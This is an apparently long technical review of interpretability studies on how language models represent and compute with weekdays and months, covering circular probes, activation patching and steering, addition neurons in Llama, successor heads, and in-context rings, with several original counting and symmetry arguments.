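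They made 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months. Patching the circle had a strong effect in early layers but stopped working at about layers 15 to 17. At that point, attention copies the day from the weekday token to the last token of the prompt, so changing the weekday token in later layers no longer affects the answer.

To check whether fitting the probe had created the circle, the researchers also tried the autoencoder's plane, which they had found without using any weekday sums. In Mistral's layer 8, this plane put the new day's answer 2.01 points ahead of the old one in the output scores, compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. The autoencoder's plane transferred better to other layers. At layer 6, it put the new answer 2.32 points ahead, while the probe from layer 8 left the two answers nearly tied.

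Mistral encodes the day in the angle around the circle, according to a further experiment at layer 5. Engels and colleagues moved the point over a grid of 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, from zero to twice the normal radius, and recorded only the highest-scoring day at each position. This method assigns every position to one of the seven days, so the results can't show whether the probabilities changed gradually or suddenly as the point moved from one day to the next.

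### Fourteen labellings, one probe

The researchers chose to number the days forwards, with Monday as 0. Starting from Thursday or numbering the days in reverse would have given exactly the same results, as the following original proof shows for all 14 rotations and reflections of the day numbers.

1. Let p be one of these 14 relabellings. It turns or flips the target heptagon, so c(p(a)) = Qc(a), where Q is the matrix of that turn or flip.
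2. Turning or flipping a plane changes no lengths, so the distance from P**z** to c(a) equals the distance from QP**z** to Qc(a). Every probe P for the old targets therefore has a partner QP with the same loss for the new targets, and the reverse is also true. The smallest possible loss stays the same, and QP achieves it if P did before.
3. The pseudoinverse of QP is P⁺Q⁻¹, because Q changes no lengths. The new recipe for writing in day b is therefore

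   **m** + P⁺Q⁻¹(Qc(b) − QP**m**) = **m** + P⁺(c(b) − P**m**),

   which is the vector that the old recipe gave.

The network receives identical vectors under all 14 labellings, so it gives identical answers. The same argument applies to the 24 rotations and reflections of the months.

Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and we write in Thursday. With Monday as 0, Thursday's target lies at 154 degrees. If we add one to every day's number, the target moves to 206 degrees, but the new probe turns by the same amount, so the network still receives Thursday's vector. A successful patch produces "Saturday" either way. If we write in Friday instead, the network receives a different vector, and the answer should change to "Sunday".

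The experiment tests whether the vectors that come from the word "Thursday" lie in a particular position, and whether later layers use that position to work out an answer. The researcher knows which vectors are Thursday's from the word in each prompt. The experiment could not show that Monday belongs at zero degrees or that the week runs anticlockwise, because the researcher can change both without changing any vector.

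The proof also holds if the targets rotate by an angle that isn't a whole number of days, such as 10 degrees, because Q can be any rotation. The choice of angle affects only the axes that the researcher draws, so it's still just as clear which vector came from which day.

Most other relabellings change the loss. The 5,040 possible labellings fall into 360 sets of 14, and all the labellings in a set give the same loss. On an ideal circle in a plane, only the set that contains calendar order fits perfectly. If we tripled every day's number, the best probe would do no better than one that put every day at the centre, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated.

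A low loss is therefore evidence of calendar order, but the evidence is weaker when the probe can use more dimensions. The averages for the seven days span at most six dimensions. If they spanned all six, a probe with access to those dimensions could put the averages on a heptagon in any order. Reducing the vectors to five dimensions before fitting limits this only slightly. The autoencoder's plane is a stricter test because it has only two dimensions and the days already form a circle in it.

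### Smooth steering near the output

So far the targets have been seven separate points, but a fitted circle also has arcs between them. If a position halfway between Monday and Tuesday represents something, such as midnight, the circle is a continuous ring and has many more symmetries than a heptagon.

Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral's layer 30, the vector for "Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday after the words "very early on" and slightly towards Tuesday after "very late on". They took this as a sign that the circle can represent time as a continuous quantity.

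Stronger evidence seemed to come from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded its vectors at the last token of the prompt in layer 28, close to the output. They averaged the vectors for questions with the same correct answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

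Moving the model's vector along this curve in 50 steps shifted its answer gradually from one day to the next. On the way from Monday to Thursday, for example, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving the vector along a straight line between the same two averages, which cuts across the inside of the circle, made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle some went to words that weren't days.

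To measure this difference, the researchers drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for the seven answers and calculated the total distance between the steered outputs and that curve. It was 0.34 for steering along the circle and 0.93 for steering in a straight line. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because steering along the circle changed only 64 dimensions of the vector and left the rest unchanged, while steering in a straight line replaced the whole vector.

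The output probabilities also form a circle. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. Distances along the circle of vectors had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the circle of outputs. The correlation was 0.89 when Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distances between vectors in a straight line.

We can learn little from this correlation about which vector goes with which output. If both circles were perfectly regular, we could pair Monday's vector with Tuesday's output, Tuesday's with Wednesday's and so on, and every distance would still match. Any of the 14 rotations and reflections would give the same correlation. The steering experiment does settle the pairing, because putting Monday's vector into the network produces the output "Monday".

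This result doesn't settle whether the arcs have content. The positions between the seven weekday averages all come from a curve the researchers drew, so the model may never produce them on its own. With only a few layers left before the output, mixing the vectors for two answers could just mix their probabilities.

### Seven steps in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues tested this by drawing the same kind of curve at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, on the weekday token. Their sentences didn't ask for a day, so the need to answer with one couldn't force the result into seven categories. They then moved the vector around the ring at constant speed and measured how fast the model's output and later vectors changed.

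Both changed in steps. Moving the vector had little effect near each weekday, but a movement of the same size had a much larger effect partway to the next day. The contrast grew from layer to layer, so it wasn't just a product of the final step that turns vectors into word probabilities. Steering at layer 28 instead made the output change much more smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found.

The researchers also measured sensitivity directly, as how much the vector at layer 28 changes in response to a tiny change at layer 2. They mapped it across the plane around the ring and found seven minima, one at each weekday. The areas of low sensitivity extended outward from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found that the vectors a network produces in normal use often sit in areas of low sensitivity, separated by more sensitive boundaries. On that reading, the ring contains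 seven normal states, and the arcs between them are the boundaries.

How strong the pattern is depends on the direction of the change and on the model:

| How many times as sensitive between days as at them | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changes along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Changes in all directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The difference is large in Llama and Mistral for movement around the ring, but modest over all directions, and it almost disappears in GPT-2 XL. The evidence for seven states therefore comes mainly from movement around the ring in the two larger models.

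The seven day names among the possible outputs could also explain the pattern. When Gupta and colleagues excluded these names and recalculated the probabilities, the changes became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The names therefore strengthen the pattern but don't fully explain it.

The smooth and step-like results are compatible because they concern different circles. At layer 2, the vector on the weekday token represents the day in the question. At layer 28, the vector on the last token represents the day in the answer. Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. They found steps when they moved the question's day at layer 2 and smooth change when they moved the answer's day at layer 28.

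Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, found the same division in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Changing the starting month in a calendar sum altered the answer in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. Moving the last token's vector towards one typical of a different answer did so in roughly the last third. Weekday and clock sums showed the same switch. A smooth response in layer 28 therefore reflects how the model turns an answer into probabilities, and doesn't establish how the model represented the day it read.

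### What might lie between two days

If the arcs of the ring represent something, some inputs should produce vectors that lie on them. The time of day is the obvious candidate. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that combined 22 clock times with each of the seven days, such as three o'clock on Monday. They found that 99.8% of the variation with the hour lay outside the plane of the weekday circle.

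The small remainder was in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported. Early times moved the vector towards the previous day and late times towards the next, but never by more than 6.30 degrees. If the ring represented time evenly, each day would span about 51 degrees, and the last hours before midnight would be more than 20 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

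The shifts also had no visible effect on the model's predictions. Gupta and colleagues used sentences that break off before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and moved Wednesday's vector up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). A shift of the same size outside the ring, along the direction that separates late from early, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore does use a representation of the time of day, but it lies outside the ring.

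Uncertainty is a more promising candidate, because the probabilities at layer 28 change smoothly, which looks like growing doubt between two days. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences with different degrees of doubt, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the vectors moved 21% to 27% of the way to the centre along one day's spoke, without turning towards the other day. When the sentence made the other day more likely, most of the vectors lay along that day's spoke instead.

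The average of two such clusters can fall between the days even when no single vector does, so the researchers analysed the clusters separately. This worked for days two or three steps apart, but the spokes for neighbouring days were too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the disputed arcs lie between neighbouring days. A vector halfway between Monday and Wednesday would lie on Tuesday, where nobody would expect to find doubt between Monday and Wednesday.

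Wurgaft and colleagues found further support for this picture when they asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B about intervals of up to 20 days. The model was less certain about longer intervals, and the average vectors for shorter and longer intervals formed separate circles, stacked into a rough cylinder. Steering around any of the first three circles still took the answer through the days in order. Greater uncertainty therefore moved the vectors from one circle to another rather than along a single circle.

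To look for content that nobody had thought of, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens from ordinary web pages, each ending in a weekday. In the plane of the circle, the vectors for any one day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the gaps between them at first appeared to be filled with vectors.

Most of this scatter came from the surrounding text shifting all seven days together. To remove that shift, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven resulting vectors. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, and seven clusters appeared. The circles from different excerpts lined up without being rotated.

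However, the excerpts could only show what happens when the last word is the name of a day. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral's layer 8, the word "weekend" lies on the circle between Saturday and Sunday. Among the months, "winter" lies between December and January. These intermediate points are meaningful, but they come from separate words and don't show that the circle represents every moment in between.

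Gupta and colleagues mention several limits to their case. The high sensitivity between days might depend on the curve they drew, although they point out that anyone who steers along such a curve would face the same problem. Researchers don't yet know what causes areas of low sensitivity, or whether such an area reliably marks the vectors that a network normally produces. Weekdays are also a favourable case for finding separate states, because there are only seven. A circle of colours, which shade into one another, might behave differently. The seven points do lie in calendar order, so the results don't make the weekday circle an illusion.

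### Fourteen matchings or every angle

The dispute affects how much the circle leaves undetermined. If the ring represented the week as continuous time, with each moment at its own angle, shifting every moment by any fixed amount would keep all the distances around the ring the same. A given point could then stand for any moment of the week, and infinitely many matchings between points and moments would fit.

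If the arcs carry no content, there are only seven points to match with seven days, and 14 matchings fit. For the day that Llama reads in its early layers, the evidence favours this smaller number. Someone who had the network's weights but no token names could use the seven minima in sensitivity to find where the days lie on the ring, but couldn't tell which one was Monday if the minima were all alike.

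An extra word on the circle could reduce the number further. Suppose "weekend" lies exactly midway between Saturday and Sunday, and we have to match eight names to eight unlabelled points. Only one point has both neighbours half a step away, so it must be "weekend". Saturday and Sunday must then lie on either side of it, which leaves two matchings: the correct one, and the reflection that swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday and Thursday with Tuesday. Wednesday, directly opposite "weekend", is the only day that has the same point in both matchings.

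## Calendar arithmetic in Llama and the missing first weekday

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, the May 2026 study by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, shows that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by treating August as the number 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. A model that places the months on a circle could instead find the answer by going halfway around it.

Numbering the months requires a first month, customarily January, whereas rotating a circle requires no starting point. There is less agreement on the first weekday, and Feucht and colleagues used a different numbering in each of three parts of their study.

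### Moving a sum from one question to another

The researchers asked Llama questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and plain sums such as "6+8=". To find where the model holds each piece of information, they looked for a small set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix R, along which they could swap one item between two questions. If **h** is the model's vector for one question and **s** is its vector for another, the swap replaces **h** with

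**h** + R(Rᵀ**s** − Rᵀ**h**).

Everything outside the chosen directions stays unchanged. For example, replacing the starting month in "two months after April" with the one from "six months after October" should change the answer to December, two months after October.

At the last token of the question, eight of the vector's 4,096 dimensions were enough to do this. Just before the neurons of layer 18 act, swapping the starting month gave the expected answer in 93.4% of test cases, and swapping the number of months did so in 97.5%. Immediately after those neurons act, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, and the researchers could swap the answer instead. The two inputs therefore combine in layer 18.

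To test whether the result is a month or a number, the researchers patched it between calendar questions and plain sums. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers such questions without patching. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, it tended to print "14".

Patching part of the vector from month problems into plain sums produced the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting "114" as correct when "14" was expected. Calendar sums never reach 100, so the patched part may contain nothing about hundreds. These patches never made Llama more likely to answer with a month.

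The patches also gave different numbers for sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15, which both lead to March. A model that only turned a circle of months would end at the same point for both sums.

Similarly, probes found the circle of starting months at the month's own token, but no reliable circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Engels and colleagues had found a circle of answers in layer 25 of Mistral and suggested that the model might be using the clock or pizza method. In Llama, the circle of answers seems to appear only well after the model has computed the sum.

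But the missing circle is weaker evidence than the patches, because the probes covered only the five directions of greatest variation. In Mistral, the circle of answers became visible only after the researchers subtracted what the starting day and the number of days each explained separately.

### Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10

Llama's numbers lie on circles too. These circles are easier to describe by their period, the number of steps in one full turn. On a circle of period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 share a point.

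Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a separate circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that three mid-sized models add numbers with a version of the clock method. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes to Llama's vectors for plain sums and found circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the same probes to calendar questions, they also found the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, although weekdays repeat every 7 days and months every 12 months.

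Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company involved in the study, works through 6 + 8 on three of these circles:

- With period 2, the inputs are 0 and 0, and the result is 0.
- With period 5, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the result is 4.
- With period 10, the inputs are 6 and 8, and the result is 4.

These results fit 14, but they also fit 4 and 24. The circle of period 10 already determines the other two results, so the smaller circles add no information. They do help distinguish the right answer from its neighbours. When the researchers switched off the two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

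None of these periods matches the twelve months of a year. Twelve steps return to the starting point on the month circle, but end two steps past it on a circle of period 10. The sums 2, 14 and 26 all mean February, yet they lie at three different points on the circle of period 10. Later layers therefore have to convert several different sums to the same month, a step that a model rotating around a circle of twelve would not need.

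To test whether Llama uses the circles, the researchers moved a calendar question to the position for a chosen sum on several of them at once. On average, the answers moved to the month, day or hour for that sum. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, so Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The effect also varied between questions, mostly failing for "three months after January" but working well for "seven months after January".

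### The 28 neurons that add

Much of the addition in layer 18 comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. The researchers chose them because their outputs point largely along the directions that hold the answer to a plain sum. Sixteen neurons meet the same standard for months and 15 for weekdays, and all of these are among the 28.

Each neuron multiplies two readings of the model's vector. In one neuron, the first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. Adding angles requires multiplication, which these neurons supply here and attention supplied in the small transformers. The outputs of neurons with the same period then add up to a total that indicates the sum's position on the circle for that period.

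The researchers compared Llama's accuracy with and without these neurons:

| | Llama unchanged | Only the 28 left on in layer 18 | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 days | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months, adding 1 to 12 months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for nearly all of layer 18's contribution to calendar questions. Llama still does much better than guessing without them, so other parts of the model must hold some information about the answer. Reversing the sign of the neurons' outputs reduced accuracy more than switching them off did, to 20.4% for weekdays and 14.6% for months.

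### Passing December

Llama answered every question about months correctly when the starting month's number plus the number of months added was at most 12, but only 55.0% when the sum went past December. For weekdays, numbered from Monday as 1 to Sunday as 7, it answered 95.2% correctly when the sum was at most 7 and 64.9% when it was larger. If Llama found its answers by rotating around a circle, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January".

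The length of the interval might explain this difference. The questions added up to 24 months or 14 days, and every long interval goes past the end of the year or week. Feucht and colleagues report enough percentages to recover the number of correct answers and separate out the longer intervals:

| | Sum stays within the cycle | Sum passes the end, adding at most one cycle | Adding more than one cycle |
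|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Months | 66 of 66 | 52 of 78 | 70 of 144 |
| Weekdays | 20 of 21 | 25 of 28 | 25 of 49 |

For weekdays, the gap nearly disappears in questions that add at most seven days. Most of the gap comes from longer intervals, which pass the end of the week whichever day it begins on. The accuracy figures are therefore almost no evidence that Monday, or any other day, comes first.

The gap remains for the month questions, and the number of months added can't explain all of it. Llama correctly answered every question that stays within the year, and these questions include every addition from 1 to 11 months. If accuracy depended only on the number of months added, Llama could therefore fail only on the twelve questions that add 12. But it failed on 26 questions that add at most twelve months, so at least 14 of these errors depend on the starting month.

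The size of the deficit depends heavily on the test. When Engels and colleagues tested the slightly older Llama 3 8B on months, its only mistake was on nine months from May, so it correctly answered 77 of the 78 questions that count past December. On weekdays, though, it did much worse than Llama 3.1, which got 45 of 49 right in the later study.

The two studies used different models, prompts and answer formats, so we can't tell which of these caused their results to differ. Wording alone can have a large effect. When Feucht and colleagues asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, Llama's accuracy on months fell from 81.3% to 18.8%.

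A near-perfect score wouldn't show that a model computes by rotating around a circle, because a model that adds ordinary numbers and correctly converts each sum to a month would score just as well. Many of Llama's errors seem to arise in that conversion. When activations from month questions it got wrong were patched into a plain addition problem, the model still gave the right total 63% of the time. For example, Llama could compute 30 for "twenty months after October" and then name the wrong month. The researchers didn't study how the model converts sums into months.

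*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, extended the questions to sums of 96, where overall accuracy fell to 36.3%. The team then trained a small set of extra weights to bring the representations of starting months and intervals closer to perfect circles at layer 18. This training never used the correct answers, yet accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as with ordinary training.

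When Todd and colleagues copied only the sharpened circles into the original model, accuracy rose by just one point, to 37.3%. The training must therefore have reduced errors mainly by changing other parts of the vectors, rather than by sharpening the circles.

The ideal circles had no orientation of their own, so before training, Todd and colleagues had to turn or flip each one to match the circle already in Llama.

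### Three numberings of the week

January counted as 1 throughout the study of months. For weekdays, Feucht and colleagues used a different numbering in each part:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Measuring accuracy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Patching to and from plain sums | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Steering on the circles | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

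The researchers assumed the first numbering. They inferred the second from the patches, where a weekday question whose sum should have been 6 made Llama print 10 in a plain sum, and other sums were also four too high. They chose the third because it gave the most consistent results when they moved the sum around the circles. They call the situation messy and don't claim to understand how Llama numbers the weekdays. They are confident that the addition neurons matter for weekday questions, because accuracy drops when those neurons are switched off.

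A model can do correct weekday arithmetic with any starting number for Monday, as long as it uses the same numbering to read a day and to convert a sum back into a day. If Monday is 5 in both steps, "two days after Monday" gives 7, which converts to Wednesday.

Dates often use 8 for August, so a model may learn from its training text to treat the two as equivalent and number the months from January. People write weekdays as numbers much less often, and they disagree about whether the week starts on Sunday or Monday. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the lack of a standard numbering explains the confusion over weekdays, but they didn't test this by changing the training text.

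Results from Pythia-1.4B suggest that Monday's place in the count may depend on the model. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) trained a probe to read the last digit of numbers from the model's early vectors, then applied it to other ordered words, including days, months and letters. With Monday and January each counted as first, the probe gave the right digit in 94 of 102 cases, though that total doesn't separate weekdays from the other words.

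### One numbering or several

The second and third numberings could be the same one. A number's position on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 depends only on its last digit, so Saturday has the same position whether it is numbered 0 or 10. If we continue the patching numbers past Sunday, which is 11, the next Monday is 12 and Friday is 16. The last digits from Saturday to Friday then run from 0 to 6, as in the steering experiment.

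For this to work, Llama would have to treat the steering number 5 as 15, which is Thursday, rather than as 5, which is Monday. The steering experiment changed only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so anything else in the vector that distinguished 5 from 15 would have stayed the same. If Monday counts as 5, 67 of the 98 weekday questions have sums between 10 and 19, so the rest of the vector would usually indicate a number in that range.

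This explanation is an original calculation from the published numberings, and some of the evidence fits it poorly. Feucht and colleagues found that circles with longer periods, which could distinguish 5 from 15, had little effect on weekday answers. They also compared the vectors that Llama uses to score possible outputs. "Tuesday" was most similar to "16" and "Wednesday" to "17", while "Saturday" resembled "20" and "30". The last digits match the patching numbers, but in a continued count 16 would be Friday. These similarities therefore fit only if the tens digit doesn't matter, but the explanation for steering depends on that digit.

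If Monday is 5, some information about the tens must still reach the later layers. Otherwise Llama couldn't distinguish a sum of 6 (Tuesday) from a sum of 16 (Friday). This information could come from the longer circles, or from traces of the starting day and the number of days.

A more selective steering experiment could test the explanation. Researchers could sort the weekday questions by their original sums, counting Monday as 5, and set the last digit to 5 in all of them. If Llama has one continuing count, the answer should depend on the original sum:

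| Original sum | Sum after steering | Expected answer |
|---|---:|---|
| 6 to 9 | 5 | Monday |
| 10 to 19 | 15 | Thursday |
| 20 to 25 | 25 | Sunday |

If steering instead acts through a separate, fixed numbering with Saturday as 0, the answer should be Thursday in all three groups.

Llama could also number the days differently as inputs and as outputs. The patched sums were four too high, but this doesn't show whether Monday counts as 5 before the addition or whether Llama adds the extra 4 later. To find out, researchers could patch the starting day of a weekday question into a question about hours, where swaps of the starting hour worked 94.0% of the time. If "Monday" replaced the hour in a question that adds three hours, an answer of 08:00 would suggest that Monday counts as 5, and 04:00 would suggest 1.

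The third possibility is noise. One of several numberings will always fit best, even if none of them describes the model. A fairer test would choose the numbering on half of the questions and check it on the other half, then repeat this with new wordings. A numbering that describes the model should fit best each time, by a similar margin.

The errors that Engels and colleagues published for Llama 3 8B show why a small test isn't enough. If the model numbered the week from a particular day, it should make fewer errors on questions that don't run past the end of that week. It made 20 errors on 49 questions, and for any choice of first day, 21 of them stay within the week. If the first day made no difference, we would expect about 8.6 errors among those 21. There are 5 errors with Saturday first, 6 with Sunday, 7 with Monday or Friday, 8 with Wednesday, and 11 with Tuesday or Thursday. Saturday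 has the fewest, but its lead is too small to identify it as the first day. Questions that stay within the week also add fewer days on average, which may make them easier.

Feucht and colleagues tested only Llama-3.1-8B and only questions that count forwards. Questions such as "what month is four months before July?" would show whether the same neurons subtract. They would also provide a second test of the numbering, because the difficult answers should then be those that pass back from January to December. For weekdays, more errors at the same boundary in both directions would be better evidence of a first day than any of the three numberings alone.

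## Tests that change which day follows which

A model that continues "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday" has learned which way the week runs, even though neither an evenly spaced circle nor a symmetric table of word counts has a direction. In 2023, researchers described attention heads that map each item in a sequence to the next. Other experiments changed the order itself, either by using prompts that made different days neighbours or by editing the weights that store the order of the months.

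### Heads that step to the next item

Gould and colleagues named these components successor heads. To find them, they passed a word's embedding in each model through the first layer of neurons, then through a single attention head, then directly to the unembedding. A head passed the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scored higher than the other six days. The test words also included months, letters, numbers up to 200 and words such as "first" and "second". For days and months, the head had to map the last item back to the first.

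A head counted as a successor head if it passed the test for more than half of the words. Gould and colleagues found such heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion weights, although GPT-2 Large had none. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head scored eight times as high as the runner-up. The researchers also removed each head's direct contribution to the output on 64 numbered lists from real documents. In all 64, removing the successor head's contribution lowered the score of the correct next item the most.

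The step to the next item seems to happen in the head. When the researchers estimated the model's prediction from the vectors that enter the head, the estimate was the next item less than 1% of the time. For "Sunday", a typical estimate was "morning".

A successor head maps each day to the next, which rules out reflections, since they reverse the order of the week. All seven rotations are still consistent with the head, so it doesn't determine which vector represents Monday.

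Even the direction of the cycle depends on knowing which vectors belong to the same token. A successor head takes one of seven input vectors and raises the score of one of seven output vectors. If we erase the names from both sets and restore them separately, then for any of the 5,040 ways of naming the inputs, some naming of the outputs makes the head correct. The seven pairs form a cycle only once we know which input and output vectors belong to the same token.

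The weights might supply this knowledge. Gould and colleagues fitted a map from input vectors to output vectors on part of the vocabulary, and it gave the right word for 97.4% of 1,000 held-out words. If it works as well for weekdays, someone could match their input and output vectors and so recover the direction of the week without knowing any day's name.

### A possible first month

Successor heads give higher scores to items after the right answer than to items before it. A head that treated the year as a pure cycle would not generally score later months higher.

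This bias appeared when Gould and colleagues changed a month's number inside Pythia-1.4B by replacing the vector for its last digit. When the new digit was higher, the head gave the month after the new one in 53% of cases. It did much worse when the new digit was lower, as in changing March to January. The head may therefore treat the months partly as a line that starts in January, which would break the symmetry between them.

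The evidence is weaker for weekdays. The digit vectors couldn't steer them, and Gould and colleagues' probe got 94 of 102 words right but missed Friday, Saturday and Sunday.

Other models may continue sequences differently. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE correctly continued between 76% and 81% of five-item sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers. In the two OLMo models, the leading candidates for successor heads put at least 78% of their attention on the current token, as Gould and colleagues' account predicts, but the leading candidate in Pythia 1B put 91% on the previous token.

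### Counting backwards

The fact that Tuesday follows Monday is enough to work out the day before Tuesday, but a model has to use that fact in reverse. The calendar questions in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, and those of Haim and McNamee and of Engels and colleagues, all require counting forwards. The evidence about counting backwards comes from lists and artificial cycles.

*The Position Curse* (2026) reports that language models find items in a list much more reliably when they count from the start than when they count from the end. This held for Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models, with lists of 5, 10 and 20 items. When asked to count backwards, one Qwen model kept choosing the same few items regardless of the position requested. These lists differ from the week, which has no end to count back from and whose order a model learns in training rather than from a prompt.

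A closer comparison, using an artificial cycle, comes from *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024), which trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 made-up entities arranged in three different cyclic orders. The training text stated which entity was one, two, three or four steps clockwise or anticlockwise from another. For some distances, one direction appeared only in combination with other steps, never as a separate fact. The network still correctly answered between 94% and 99% of questions about those missing facts. With enough related facts to learn from, a network can therefore infer one direction from the other.

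The usual training method doesn't itself favour either direction. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models*, argues that next-token prediction assigns the same likelihood to a text and its reversal. For two words, the reason is that

P(Monday first) × P(Tuesday next, given Monday) = P(Tuesday second) × P(Monday before it, given Tuesday).

Both sides are the probability of "Monday Tuesday", so the direction a successor head learns comes from the order of words in the training text.

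### A week with different neighbours

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt can make a model represent familiar words in a new arrangement. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a ring or grid that the model never saw. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences in which neighbouring words from the ring or grid appeared next to each other. As the prompt grew, the words' average vectors came to form the same ring or grid.

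With weekdays, the new order conflicted with the calendar order the model had already learned. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days into a ring that linked days that aren't neighbours in the calendar, and filled the prompt with random pairs of neighbours from that ring. At layer 21, the first two principal components still contained the calendar circle, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

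The model's predictions changed more completely than its vectors did. At first it predicted the days' calendar neighbours, but it soon stopped, and with more examples it gradually began to predict their neighbours in the new ring. Either neighbour counted as correct, so the experiment tested which days were next to each other but not the direction of the ring.

As the prompt grew, neighbours in the shuffled order moved closer together in the third and fourth components. An existing circle could explain the ring in those components, but not this movement. The co-occurrence theory predicts extra circles for a regular week at frequencies 2 and 3, which place days three and two apart, respectively, next to each other. If the shuffled order matched one of these circles, the ring could have been visible from the start.

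A second ring can greatly reduce the number of assignments that fit. The following count is original and treats both rings as perfectly regular. Seven days can form 23 rings in which no calendar neighbours are adjacent. In two of these, every step covers the same number of days, so all 14 rotations and reflections of the calendar also preserve the new ring. For each of the other 21, only the identity and one reflection preserve both rings.

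One possible new order is Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Tuesday, Sunday, Thursday, Saturday. Reflecting the calendar around Monday swaps Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. This reverses the new ring but keeps the same days next to each other. Someone who knew both orders and saw both rings without labels could identify Monday's vector and narrow each of the others down to two days. The extra information comes from the prompt, which pairs the days by name.

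### How a prompt can produce a ring

Park and colleagues suggest that the model rearranges its vectors to find the structure and then uses that structure to predict the next word. Using rings of unrelated words rather than weekdays, they moved one word's vector to another word's position in the first two components. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the second word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the change. Moving the vector in three components raised this to 77%.

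*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads that copies from earlier text. If "sand" followed "apple" before, the circuit predicts "sand" after the next "apple". One head adds information about each token to the token after it, and the other uses that information to find what followed the current token last time.

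On a four-by-four grid of words, Llama-3.1-8B gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words. Removing the 32 attention heads that best fit the copying role reduced this probability to about 40%, but the grid remained visible in the vectors. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced the probability to about 30% and disrupted the grid. Removing 32 random heads left the probability at about 85%.

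Previous-token heads could produce the grid by mixing each word's vector with its neighbours' vectors. Arditi took 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its grid neighbours. The grid appeared after this single step.

The same step would also produce a ring of seven days. If each day's vector gains the average of its two neighbours' vectors, any wave of frequency k around the new ring grows by the factor

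1 + cos(2πk/7),

which is 1.62 for frequency 1, 0.78 for frequency 2 and 0.10 for frequency 3. The once-around wave becomes the strongest, and that wave is the ring. The effect would be weaker in the weekday prompts, where only the second day of each pair has to follow a neighbour. Because the step treats both neighbours alike, the resulting ring has no direction.

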